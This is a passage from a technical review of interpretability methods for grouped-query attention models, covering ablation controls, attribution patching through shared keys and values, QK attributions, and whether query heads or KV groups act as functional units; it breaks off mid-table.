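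Venkatesh's control heads do not rule out general damage, because they come from the middle layers. If any large ablation at layer 0 disrupts the model, mid-layer controls will look harmless by comparison. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses a more suitable control, ablating random heads from a chosen layer and drawing on other layers only when that one runs out. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the matching control for KV head 1 of layer 0 is KV head 0 of the same layer. A test on ordinary text would also help, because if the model can no longer predict common words, its failure to name the capital of France is weak evidence of where it stores facts.

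It would also help to replace the head outputs with their averages instead of zeros, because zeroing removes any constant part that later layers rely on. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) reports this test on a small model trained to continue number sequences. Replacing the first layer's head outputs with their averages raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so these outputs hardly depended on the input. If Qwen2.5 could still recall facts after the same replacement in layer 0, that layer would be supplying something the model always needs, not the fact itself.

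None of this applies directly to Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose top heads for the names task are in layer 23, the last layer, where ablation changes the logits almost directly. Venkatesh links this contrast with the two larger models to his critical size. But since each ablation removes at least a quarter of a layer's heads in every model compared, it is hard to say whether the circuit moved or whether the models differ in which layer matters most when half its attention is removed.

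### The choice of facts

Venkatesh cautions that Pythia's recall circuit depends on how difficult the facts are. In both Pythia models he checked, the most important head differed between the facts chosen for each model and the easier set shared by all models.

| Model | Facts | Mean logit gap | Layer of top head | Score of top head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Chosen per model | 1.01 | 12 | 0.90 |
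| Pythia-1.4B | Shared | 1.20 | 23 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Chosen per model | 0.65 | 4 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Shared | 1.10 | 16 | 0.83 |

He interprets this as a real difference between the families, with Pythia's circuits sensitive to the input and Qwen's stable. But the logit gaps are small. A gap of 1.10 makes the correct answer only about three times as probable as its rival. With gaps this small, minor differences between prompts can easily change which head ranks first.

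The scores are also hard to reconcile with the counts. If they measure the drop in the logit gap, as the heat maps for the names task do, then ablating the top head of Pythia-6.9B alone removes about 75% of the gap on shared facts. Yet the Pythia models supposedly need at least 50 ablations to reach 80%. The scores might use another scale, or later ablations might restore part of the gap. Until this is resolved, the difference between 50 to 135 ablations and 1 is less certain than its size suggests.

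### Grouped-query attention or Qwen?

Every GQA model in the comparison belongs to the Qwen2.5 family and every MHA model to the Pythia family, so any difference between the families could produce the same result. Qwen2.5 is about a year and a half newer, and its developers trained it on up to 18 trillion tokens, compared with about 300 billion for Pythia. A model trained on many more statements of a fact may well store or retrieve it differently, whether or not its heads share values. The prompt formats also differed between the families.

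The number-comparison study by Bhardia and colleagues helps separate the two explanations because all six of its models use GQA. Four are Qwen models, and the others are Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Each model answered questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" with at least 98% accuracy. The researchers then swapped the two numbers and patched individual heads at the last position, scoring each head from 0 to 1 by how far it moved the answer.

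| Model | Highest score | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.371 | 0.204 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.332 | 0.168 | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.217 | 0.126 | 0.118 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.232 | 0.090 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.068 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models use a few sharply localised heads, while Llama and Gemma distribute the computation. They suggest that this difference comes from the model family or its training. If so, GQA alone does not produce concentrated circuits.

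The patching scores clearly support a distributed circuit in Gemma but not in Llama. Llama's top head scores 2.6 times as high as its second, a larger lead than in any of the Qwen models. The evidence for a distributed circuit in Llama comes mainly from a different test. The researchers plotted the residual stream along its two directions of greatest variation and checked whether "yes" and "no" prompts formed separate clusters. In Llama they separated by layer 13, before the top head in layer 15, whereas in the Qwen models they separated only after the layer of the top heads. A weak signal could exist earlier in Qwen without showing up in those two directions, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. Even so, Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B differ markedly in how concentrated their circuits are, although both use GQA.

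*Negative Before Positive*, a 2026 study also by Venkatesh, compares Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which it treats as an MHA model, with two Qwen2.5 models that use GQA. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct also uses GQA, so the study doesn't add evidence from another MHA model. Venkatesh looked for the layers that process good and bad news. He took activations from prompts such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today" and patched them, one layer at a time, into a run on a neutral version of the sentence. Bad news typically had its largest effect 14–27% of the way through the model, and good news 53–66%. The results were similar in all three models, which he takes as a sign that the pattern holds under both MHA and GQA. He cautions that the comparison is only approximate because the Llama and Qwen models also differ in size.

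The larger problem is that Llama-3.2-1B also uses GQA, so the study cannot show whether the pattern depends on the type of attention. The mistake does not affect the finding about layers, because patching the residual stream does not involve individual heads.

### A fair comparison

The simplest improvement would be to repeat the Qwen2.5 experiments, intervening on z. Each ablation would then silence one query head in both model families. If ablating a single query head still did 80% damage in Qwen2.5, the claim of concentration would be much stronger. If it took six or seven heads to do that much damage, the original result would mostly reflect the choice of unit to ablate.

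The comparison should also use the fraction of heads removed instead of the number, because the models have different numbers of heads. Removing 7 of the 336 query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B or 8 of the 384 in Pythia-1.4B removes 2.1% of the model's query heads. A curve of performance against this fraction would be more informative than the single point at which damage reaches 80%. Control heads should come from the same layers as the ablated heads, and both model families should receive the same prompts.

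To test the effect of removing half a layer's heads, a researcher could silence 6 of 12 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 8 of 16 in Pythia-1.4B. Pythia's heads have no natural groups, so the choice of eight matters. Silencing a random eight would show the effect of losing a typical half of the layer, while silencing the eight with the largest individual effects would be more likely to do as much damage as silencing Qwen's most damaging group. If Pythia also broke down after losing half the heads in layer 0, shared values would not be needed to explain the result in Qwen2.5.

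These changes would make the measurements comparable, but the models would still differ in training. Qwen1.5, an earlier generation from the same developer, uses MHA in its smaller models and would be a closer match for Qwen2.5 than Pythia is. Adding Llama 3 and Gemma 2 would show whether concentration is common among GQA models or particular to Qwen. Neither step would fully separate the effect of attention type from that of training data.

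Isolating the effect of sharing keys and values requires two models trained on the same data in the same order, with sharing as the only planned difference. In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) trained a model that could be half of such a pair. They based their models on the Qwen2.5 design but used MHA so that all the attention variants they compared would have the same number of parameters. Their main models have about 500 million parameters and were trained on up to 15 billion tokens. Training a GQA version with the same recipe would complete the pair. Models this small might learn induction well enough for the test, but they would probably store too few facts for a convincing study of recall. The Gemma 2 developers trained a much larger pair but released only the GQA version.

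Even a matched pair of models can differ in parameter count. Giving all 12 query heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B their own keys and values would add about 110 million parameters, roughly 7% of the model. A researcher could accept that difference or widen the GQA model's feed-forward blocks to offset it. Running both versions would show whether the difference matters. The researcher should also train each model with several random seeds, because two runs of the same design can differ in which heads they use.

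A researcher could use less compute by converting Pythia to GQA with the method of Ainslie and colleagues, then training the unconverted model for as many additional steps as the converted one. If the converted model then needed a smaller fraction of its query heads for the same task, sharing would be the likely cause, since both models started from the same weights. A null result would be harder to interpret, because heads might keep the separate jobs they learned before conversion, whereas heads trained with shared values from the start might divide the work differently.

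## Attributing behaviour through shared keys and values

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once. It multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the model's score with respect to that activation. If M is the logit difference, a the activation in the original run and a′ its value on the other prompt, then

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

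Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. In a GQA model, the gradient at a shared key or value combines the effects of several query heads, which can hide what each head does.

### How gradients add up

A value affects the output only through the heads that average it. According to the chain rule, its gradient is the sum over all these routes:

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial v_j^g} = \sum_{h \in g}\ \sum_{i \ge j} A_{ij}^h\, \frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i^h}$$

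A key acts through the scores. Raising head h's score for token j moves attention towards that token and away from the others, which changes the head output at a rate of $A_{ij}^h (v_j^g - z_i^h)$. The gradient at the key is therefore

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial k_j^g} = \sum_{h \in g}\ \sum_{i \ge j} \frac{A_{ij}^h}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \left[(v_j^g - z_i^h)\cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i^h}\right] q_i^h$$

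In an MHA model, the sum over h has one term. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it has six, and the backward pass returns only their total.

These terms can cancel. Suppose a patch changes a shared value by (2, 0) in a group of two heads.

| | Gradient at the value | Change times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Through head 0 | (1.0, 0.3) | +2.0 |
| Through head 1 | (−0.9, 0.4) | −1.8 |
| Total | (0.1, 0.7) | +0.2 |

The group scores 0.2. A researcher who kept only connections scoring at least 0.5 would discard this one as unused, although both heads use the value strongly. The total correctly estimates the effect of giving both heads the new value, but it doesn't show that neither head uses the value.

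Some heads work against each other. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small includes "negative name movers", which lower the logit of the name they attend to.

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured a similar cancellation across token positions. They ranked GPT-2 small's connections on the names task in two ways, by summing signed scores over positions and by summing absolute scores. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings made with the same method on different subsets of the data. Cancellation within groups could also change which connections rank highest, but these figures don't measure that effect.

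The key formula can also miss large effects. If a head gives token j almost no attention, $A_{ij}^h$ is close to zero and so is the head's term, even if the new key would attract most of the head's attention. The term also vanishes when the head already gives the token nearly all its attention, because $z_i^h$ then almost equals $v_j^g$. A low score for a key can therefore mean that the heads' effects cancelled out, or that the softmax was too flat at that point for the gradient to reflect the effect of changing the key.

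### Ungrouping keys and values

Ungrouping separates the terms by giving each query head its own copy of the shared key and value. The copies start out identical, so the model's output doesn't change. A researcher can then patch one copy or read its gradient without involving the other heads.

By default, TransformerLens copies keys and values only after they pass through the hooks. With ungrouping turned on, it copies the key and value weight matrices first, so a layer of Llama 3.1 8B passes 32 keys and 32 values through the hooks instead of 8 of each. The stored weights remain shared, but computing the keys and values takes four times as much arithmetic.

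The project added this option, `ungroup_grouped_query_attention`, in version 2.6.0, according to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI. Another setting, `use_split_qkv_input`, gives each head its own copy of the residual stream before the projections. Without ungrouping, the key and value projections take one copy per KV head, so a researcher can change the key for a whole group but not for a single query head.

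With separate copies, the linear estimate splits exactly by query head. The gradient at head h's copy is that head's term in the sums above, so the two heads in the example score +2.0 and −1.8, which add up to the group's 0.2.

The measured effects of real patches need not add up in this way, because later computations are nonlinear. Suppose a unit in a later feed-forward block outputs max(0, x − 1), where x starts at 0 and patching either head's copy raises x by 1. Either patch alone leaves the output at 0, but both together raise it to 1. The gradient at the starting point is zero, so the linear estimate is zero for each patch and for the pair, which is additive but misses the joint effect. A researcher should therefore use the estimates to select candidates, then actually patch those candidates, both individually and together.

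### What does an ungrouped patch mean?

One can object that an ungrouped patch gives two heads in a group different keys, which no prompt can do, so we might learn little about how the model normally works from its behaviour under the patch. This objection deserves an answer, though no published work appears to press it.

An ungrouped patch changes a shared key for one of its query heads and leaves it unchanged for the others, which no prompt could do. Path patching always does something similar to the residual stream. A researcher changes what one component receives from an earlier component, while all other components receive the original signal. No prompt could do this either, because the residual stream holds only one vector at each position. Wang and colleagues used path patching on GPT-2 small, where every head has its own keys. Both methods test one connection by holding the others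 fixed.

This defence seems right, but the objection has more force for values than for keys. Changing one head's copy of a key has an effect only through that head's scores. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, six query heads share a key of 128 numbers, and each head's score at a later position sets one condition on that key. With one later position there are only six conditions, so a change to the shared key can usually shift head 0's score by the desired amount and leave the other five unchanged. Each further position that attends to the token adds six more conditions, so beyond 21 positions (6 × 21 = 126) an exact solution generally no longer exists.

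A change to a shared value is harder to confine to one head than a change to a shared key. If heads 0 and 1 both attend to a token, changing its shared value changes what both heads write, unless one head's slice of the output matrix maps the change to zero. When the two slices write in different directions, changing the shared value normally can't reproduce a change to head 0's output alone.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) applies an ungrouped key patch to a vision-language model with 1,152 query heads, in which every four share a KV head. It recomputes one head's attention scores for the image tokens using that head's original query and the keys from another image, while the other three heads in the group keep the original keys. Repeating this for every head gives one score per head, or 1,152 in total, whereas patching the shared keys would give only 288.

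The appropriate patch depends on the question, and an ungrouped patch can't predict the effect of editing the shared key. *MetaSteer* (2026), which steers models by adapting their attention projections, notes that one key-side update shifts the attention patterns of every head in the group, each through a different query projection.

| Intervention | Query heads that receive it | Question |
|---|---|---|
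| Replace the shared key or value | The whole group | What if the model had stored a different key or value for this token? |
| Replace one head's copy | One | Does this head's use of the token's key or value matter? |
| Add an earlier head's change to the input of one copy | One | Does the earlier head influence this head through its key or value? |
| Replace one head's output z | One | Does it matter what this head writes, whatever the cause? |

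A key can be important even if patching one head's copy of it gives a low score, because the other heads in the group still read the original key and can outweigh the effect of the patch, as *A Implies B* warned for Mistral-7B. Patching the shared key avoids this problem because it changes the key for every head in the group. If the heads have opposing effects that cancel, ungrouping them and patching each copy separately can reveal those effects.

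### Key and value connections in circuit discovery

Automatic circuit discovery represents a model as a graph. The nodes are the embeddings, attention heads, feed-forward blocks and logits, and an edge connects each node to every later node that reads its output. An attention head receives three edges from each earlier node, one each for the head's query, key and value. Edge attribution patching, the method that Haklay and colleagues extend, scores an edge by multiplying the change in the earlier node's output by the gradient at the later node's input.

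Haklay and colleagues also add edges between positions. For each head, they connect the query at position i, and the key and value at every position j up to i, to the head's output at position i. To score the edge from a key, they replace that key, recompute the head's output and multiply the change by the gradient at the output:

$$\text{score} = \left(z_i^h\big[k_j \to k_j'\big] - z_i^h\right) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i^h}$$

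This computes the softmax exactly and uses a linear estimate only for what happens after the head, so a key that would attract a head's attention can score highly even if the head gave that token almost no attention before. The formula uses only one query head's output, so each head in a group gets its own score.

They tested the method on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. Their definitions give every head its own keys and values, and the size of the Llama graph suggests that the experiments did too. For one version of the names task, the graph averages 25.7 million edges. If each layer has 32 key inputs and 32 value inputs, one of each per query head, there are about 1.59 million edges within each position, so the prompts would have about 16 tokens. With 8 of each, one per KV head, there are only about 0.80 million, and the prompts would need about 32 tokens. Their example, "When Mary and John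 went to the store, John gave a drink to", has about 15 tokens including the beginning-of-text token, which fits separate key and value inputs for each query head.

Ungrouping avoids cancellation within groups here, but it also lets the method keep an earlier node's edge to query head 4's key and drop the same node's edge to query head 5's key, although the two heads share that key. When the researchers then ablate all edges outside the circuit, the two heads receive different keys. The circuit should therefore be read as a set of tested connections, which a smaller GQA model with the same sharing could not necessarily reproduce.

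Circuit sizes also depend on this choice. Ungrouping roughly doubles the number of edges in Llama-3-8B. If all four heads in a group depend on the same information in their shared key, an ungrouped circuit has four edges where a grouped circuit has one. Differences between Llama and GPT-2 in the number or percentage of edges therefore partly reflect how the researchers drew the graph. Publishing the number of distinct key and value inputs per layer would make these comparisons easier to interpret.

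### Two studies of Qwen3

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) provide an example of ungrouped path patching in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*. They studied quantisation, which stores or processes numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation, by rounding activations to four bits in Qwen3-4B and two other GQA models. To find where the damage passed through each model, they restored parts of the quantised model to their full-precision values and measured how much of the lost log-probability came back.

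For path patching, they took the change that a restored earlier head would make to the residual stream and applied it to one later head, through either the value input or the query and key inputs together. For keys and values, they replaced only the receiving head's copy, so the other heads in its group still used the quantised version. Because they restored queries and keys together, a positive result could come from the head's own query or from its copy of the shared key. Patching the two separately would show whether the signal passes through the shared key.

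They tested the 12 highest-ranked heads for each of two tasks, induction and retrieval. In the retrieval task, the model had to recall which random token was paired with another. The results for Qwen3-4B were very different:

| Test in Qwen3-4B | Induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that helped when restored alone | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Head-to-head edges that clearly helped | 6 of 120 | 0 of 122 |
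| Share recovered by restoring the top 30 heads | 0.56 | 0.71 |

Chance alone would produce about three positive edges, so the six induction edges are only suggestive. The retrieval result is clearer evidence that individual effects can't be treated as shares of a total, because no edge helped alone, yet 30 heads together recovered 71% of the loss. Restoring one head's copy of the shared key may also do too little if several heads in the group need the corrected key at once. Repeating the test with the key restored for the whole group would check this, although the heads that need to be restored together could equally be in different groups.

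Additivity also failed for induction when Sathyanarayanan and Xu restored attention patterns and values separately. Restoring the patterns recovered 0.27 and restoring the values 0.44, a total of 0.71, but restoring the complete outputs recovered only 0.56. For retrieval, restoring the top 30 heads' patterns recovered 0.47 and restoring their values 0.24, which happen to add up to the 0.71 recovered by restoring their complete outputs. The attribution estimates for individual heads likewise summed to more than the measured gap, so Sathyanarayanan and Xu used the estimates only to rank heads. In a software test, the estimates matched real patches when they quantised a single layer and the changes were small.

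Dang and colleagues handled sharing differently in their study of plural pronouns. Their patching experiments cover Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and GPT2-medium, but not Llama 3.2. In one prompt, John sees "Mary and her sister" and waves at someone, so "them" is a natural next word. The other prompt replaces "her sister" with "her bike", so "her" fits better.

In Qwen3-1.7B, query heads 12 and 13 of layer 23 had the strongest effect on the choice of pronoun. Patching their queries at the last position made no difference, while patching keys or values at the second entity ("sister" or "bike") strongly reduced the probability of "them". Each layer has 16 query heads and 8 KV heads, so both heads read from KV head 6. A query patch tests only one head, but if the key and value patches replaced the shared vectors, they tested both at once. In that case, the result shows that the information passes through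 KV head 6, but not how much each query head uses it. Measuring that would require patching each query head's copy of the keys and values separately.

Dang and colleagues next traced the signal back to earlier layers. They found several KV heads in layers 15 to 21 that affected the value at the second entity, then examined the attention patterns of the associated query heads. They singled out query head 9 of layer 17, which attended to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister" when the two people formed a plural. But a KV head doesn't write to the residual stream itself. Query heads 8 and 9 share KV head 4, and each writes through its own output slice. The attention pattern makes head 9 a plausible source of the signal, and patching the outputs of heads 8 and 9 separately would test whether head 9 is the only source.

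Their notation handles sharing correctly because it indexes queries and output matrices by query head, and keys and values by KV head. If they also stated which index each patch uses, their results would be easier to compare with those of Sathyanarayanan and Xu, whose key and value patches always affect only one query head.

### QK attributions

The methods above measure whether a key matters but not what information in it attracts attention. At Anthropic, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed QK attributions to answer that. They first use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express a residual vector as a sum of a few features. A feature is a direction that often has a recognisable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". If $f_{ia}$ is the strength of feature a at position i and $d_a$ is its direction,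 then

$$x_i = \sum_a f_{ia}\, d_a + \text{bias} + \text{error}$$

An attention score depends linearly on the query-side vector and on the key-side vector, so it expands into a sum with one term for each pair of features, plus terms for the bias and the error. A pair with a large positive term raises the score.

In one case study, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The relevant heads responded partly to names in general and partly to the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" on the key side of selected heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

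They describe the method for ordinary attention, but it extends readily to GQA. Substituting the grouped matrices into the score gives

$$s_{ij}^h = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_{a,b} f_{ia}\, f_{jb}\, \big(d_a W_Q^h\big) \cdot \big(d_b W_K^g\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

All heads in the group share the key-side vector $d_b W_K^g$, but each head has its own query-side vector $d_a W_Q^h$. In a layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, each feature has 2 key-side vectors and 12 query-side vectors. The formula leaves out rotary embeddings for simplicity.

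Running the suppression experiment in a GQA model would require ungrouping its keys. Kamath and colleagues changed the key-side feature only for selected heads, about 3–10% of the total. Removing the feature from a shared key would also change the attention scores of unselected heads in the same group.

The terms should stay separate for each head because averaging them can hide opposite effects. In another case study, Claude 3.5 Haiku used some heads that respond to matching properties and others that respond to mismatches to judge whether a banana is yellow. A "yellow" feature on the query side and a "banana" feature on the key side raised the attention scores of the first set and lowered those of the second. Suppose one head of each kind shared a KV head, with a key-side vector of (1, 0) for "banana" and query-side vectors of (2, 1) and (−2, 1) for "yellow". With both features at strength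 1, the unscaled terms would be +2 and −2, and their average would be zero.

Yet both changes can push the answer towards "Yes". The matching head attends more to "banana" and supports "Yes", while the mismatching head attends less and gives less support to "No". The changes in score can therefore cancel even when their effects on the output don't. The gradient at the shared key accounts for this because it multiplies each head's change in score by that change's effect on the output.

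QK attributions explain attention scores but not complete attention patterns. The softmax normalizes scores across all the tokens, so a head may attend to "banana" because the other tokens have low scores. Kamath and colleagues can examine the terms for those tokens too, but they have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

To connect attention with what a head copies, they also calculate "head loadings". A loading is a head's contribution to the link between a feature at one position and a feature in the next layer at another. For a source feature s at position j and a target feature t at position i, the grouped version is

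$$L^h = f_{js}\, f_{it}\, A_{ij}^h\, \big(d_s W_V^g\big)\, W_O^h\, d_t^\top$$

All heads in a group share the value-side vector $d_s W_V^g$, but each head has its own attention weight and output slice. Two heads can therefore copy the same source feature with loadings of opposite sign. These loadings can cancel in the group's total, just as the heads' gradients can cancel when summed.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) attributes attention scores to features in two GQA models, Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen3-4B Instruct. It compares how queries and keys vary together when a feature is present and when it is absent, and uses the difference to find the query and key directions that carry the feature. It also measures how much of the score these features leave unexplained. Query heads in the same group share key coordinates, so a researcher could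 apply this method to two of them and check whether they rely on the same part of the key.

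## Query head or group: evidence on the functional unit

Researchers who count query heads and researchers who count KV heads implicitly disagree about whether the functional unit in a GQA model is the query head or the group. If it is the group, its query heads should serve the same tasks, and removing any one of them should hurt those tasks. If it is the query head, roles should differ within groups. For example, one head in a Llama 3.1 8B group might fetch names from the context while the other three do something else or very little.

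Only interventions on one query head at a time can distinguish these views, because zeroing a shared value disables the whole group under either view. An intermediate answer is also possible, in which heads in a group are more alike than random heads but far from interchangeable.

### A clustering test

Suppose a study scores query heads one at a time and lists those that matter for a task. If groups act as units, the listed heads should share KV heads more often than chance predicts. To find the chance level, take one head in a layer with n query heads. Of the n − 1 others, r − 1 are in its group, so a second head drawn at random from the layer shares its KV head with probability

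$$P(\text{same group}) = \frac{r-1}{n-1}$$

Two random heads in the same layer share a group with probability 5/11, or 45%, in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3/31, or 10%, in Llama 3.1 8B. Finding a pair that shares a group is therefore very weak evidence in Qwen2.5-1.5B. For longer lists of heads, the fractions multiply, so three random heads in a Llama layer all share a group with probability 3/31 × 2/30, or 0.6%.

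| Random heads from one layer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 heads, same group | 45% | 10% |
| 3 heads, all in one group | 18% | 0.6% |
| 4 heads, all in one group | 6% | 0.02% |
| 5 heads, all in one group | 1.5% | impossible |
| 5 heads, at least two in one group | 100% | 72% |

The last row is a reason for caution with both models. Any three heads in a Qwen2.5-1.5B layer must include two from the same group, since there are only two groups. In Llama, five heads from one layer will include at least two from the same group about 72% of the time, even if groups have no functional meaning.

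In the logic circuit that Hong and colleagues found in Mistral-7B, which has Llama 3.1 8B's head layout, four of the seven same-layer pairs share a KV head, while chance predicts 7 × 3/31, or 0.68. Treating the pairs as independent, the probability of four or more is

$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}\left(\frac{3}{31}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{28}{31}\right)^{7-k} \approx 0.0024$$

Without the pair that group patching helped to find, the corresponding probability is about 1.4%.

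Each of the 14 circuit heads has three partners in its group, which makes 42 partners, counting a head once for each circuit head it partners. Eight of the 42 (19%) are also in the circuit. The figure would be about 3% if heads were placed at random, and close to 100% if groups acted as units. In this one circuit, heads that share keys and values are more likely than chance to be involved in the same task, but most partners of circuit heads are not involved.

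Results from Qwen models are harder to interpret. In Qwen2.5-3B, the three heads with the highest scores for comparing numbers all read from one KV head in layer 24. Three heads chosen at random from the same layer would do so with probability 7/15 × 6/14, or 20%. Even so, the first head had about five times the effect of the third. In Qwen3-1.7B, the two heads that most affected the choice between "her" and "them" also share a KV head, which has a probability of 1/15, or 7%, for two random heads in the same layer. Both results lean towards clustering, but two findings picked from two tasks are not a representative sample.

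The test works only if each score belongs to one query head. Venkatesh's top five heads for indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-1.5B all share a KV head, most likely because his code silenced the whole group each time. The scores must also come from the same stage of processing. *PeekKV* ranks heads by how strongly each one attends to a single earlier position over a whole response. The same measure taken at the last prompt token had an average rank correlation of only 0.58 with that ranking, compared with 0.77 at the first generated token. On a coding benchmark, the correlation at the first generated token was only 0.41 until the researchers skipped tokens that only set up formatting. Two heads that behave similarly while the model reads a prompt may therefore behave differently once it starts to write.

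### Why compression methods label whole groups

Several methods for shrinking the KV cache assign one label to a whole group, and a reader could easily mistake these labels for findings about function. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) divides heads into retrieval heads, which need access to the whole context, and streaming heads, which need only the first few tokens and the most recent ones. In a GQA model, the method assigns one of these labels to each KV head.

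Each KV head gets a number α between 0 and 1, called a gate, which mixes two versions of the group's output:

$$\alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{streaming attention}$$

All gates start at 1. Xiao and colleagues then hide ten random 32-word passkeys in a long text, ask the model to recall them, and adjust the gates without changing the model's weights. One part of the training objective keeps the final hidden states close to those of the original model, and another pushes the gates towards zero. A gate that stays high marks a group whose output the model needs in full. This measures an effect on the model's output, which is better evidence than an attention pattern, but it covers all the group's query heads at once.

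*Autonomy-of-Heads* uses only the model's weights to compute each query head's QK map and the map's effective rank, which measures how many directions contribute substantially to it. In the models studied, heads with a low effective rank tended to attend far back in the context, so the method treats a low effective rank as a sign of a retrieval head. It then averages the effective ranks within each group and gives every head in the group the same label.

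Averaging effective rank across a group can obscure the low-rank head that the method is meant to find. For example, the four heads of one group might have effective ranks of 20, 100, 100 and 100, while all four heads of another have 75. The averages are 80 and 75, so if only one group can keep its full cache, the second group keeps it and the head with a rank of 20 loses access to most of the context. We can also expect some similarity in effective rank within a group, whatever its heads do, because their QK maps share a key matrix. If a few directions dominate that matrix, every head in the group will tend to have a low effective rank.

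PeekKV also scores query heads individually, but it adds the scores within each group. A group with one head at 0.90 and three at 0.02 gets 0.96, and so does a group with four heads at 0.24. Both groups receive the same share of the cache, although a single head accounts for nearly all the score in the first.

All three methods work at group level because deleting a cached key and value saves memory only if no query head in the group needs them. If three heads of a Llama group need only recent tokens and the fourth needs a name from 5,000 tokens back, the key and value for that name must stay in the cache. Skipping them in the other three heads saves some arithmetic but no memory. An engineer would therefore label groups rather than individual heads even if every head in the group had an entirely different function.

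### How group labels inflate the count

Labelling whole groups also makes long-range heads look more common than they are. Suppose that a fraction p of query heads need the full context, that they are scattered independently, and that a group must keep its full cache if any member needs it. The fraction of groups that keep it is

$$1-(1-p)^r$$

If a quarter of the query heads (p = 0.25) need everything kept, and they are distributed independently across groups of four, about 68% of the groups (1 − 0.75⁴) would contain at least one such head and have to keep everything.

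| Group size r | Example | Groups kept if 25% of heads need the full context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any MHA model | 25% |
| 2 | Gemma 2 2B | 44% |
| 4 | Llama 3.1 8B | 68% |
| 6 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 82% |
| 7 | Qwen2.5-7B | 87% |

If the long-range heads instead filled whole groups, the figure would stay at 25% for every group size. The share of groups that a model needs to keep could therefore show how its heads cluster, if someone also measured the share of individual query heads.

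This calculation seems to apply to figures reported by Xiao and colleagues. They found a lower proportion of retrieval heads in Llama-2-7B, which uses MHA, than in Llama 3 and Mistral, which use GQA. On a test that hides one fact in a long document, their method roughly matched full attention when 25% of heads kept the full cache in the MHA model and 50% did in the GQA model. The 50% falls between the 25% expected with complete clustering and the 68% expected with no clustering.

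That reading assumes the same share of long-range heads in both models, but there is little reason to assume this, since the models come from different generations and had different training. If only 16% of the GQA model's query heads needed the full context and they were scattered independently, 50% of groups would still contain at least one. Xiao and colleagues also chose the two percentages as deployment settings, and a model that does well at 50% might have done nearly as well at 40%. The comparison is therefore compatible with strong clustering, weak clustering or none.

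A better experiment would use a single model. Streaming attention only hides tokens from a head's own attention pattern, so a researcher could train one gate per query head in Llama 3 8B. This would take 1,024 gates instead of 256, still a tiny number compared with the model's size. If the four gates in a group usually fell on the same side of the threshold, and did so more often than gates from different groups in the same layer, that would be good evidence that the group is the unit for long-range retrieval.

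### Evidence for the query head

The closest existing work to that experiment is *HydraHead*, by Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026). They converted Qwen3-1.7B into a hybrid in which some query heads keep ordinary attention and the rest use linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary. To decide which heads would keep ordinary attention, they patched each query head's output with its value from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the logit difference fell. They held later attention outputs fixed so that other heads could not compensate, then traced which earlier heads fed the important ones.

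Only 29 of the model's 448 query heads, or 6.5%, lowered the score by at least 1% of the gap between the two prompts. Another 407 changed it by less than 0.5%. Removing the few highest-ranked heads reduced retrieval from nearly perfect to a small fraction, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heads reduced it far less.

Tan and colleagues use these results to argue that heads are a better unit than layers. They do not compare heads with KV groups, but one of their statistics is relevant. They computed the Gini coefficient of head importance for each layer, which is 0 when all heads matter equally and approaches 1 when only one head matters. It averaged 0.622 and ranged from 0.399 to 0.915. The model has 16 query heads and 8 KV heads per layer. If the two query heads in every group mattered equally, the coefficient could not exceed 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, its value when only one group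 matters.

The layer at 0.915 exceeds that limit. With the standard formula, a coefficient this high for 16 heads requires the top head to hold at least 82% of the layer's total importance, which leaves at most 18% for its partner. So in at least one layer, two heads that share keys and values differ greatly. That layer may contribute little to retrieval overall, and equal partners could produce the average of 0.622.

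A comparison Tan and colleagues made for another purpose is also informative. They tried several ways of choosing which quarter of the heads would keep full attention, then trained each hybrid the same way. The "fixed" choice kept the last quarter of each layer, heads 12 to 15, which make up two complete groups. The random choice took heads from anywhere in the layer, and four heads drawn this way include only 0.4 complete groups on average.

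| Heads that keep full attention | One item, up to 32K tokens | One item, 64K to 256K | Several items, up to 32K | Several items, 64K to 256K | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
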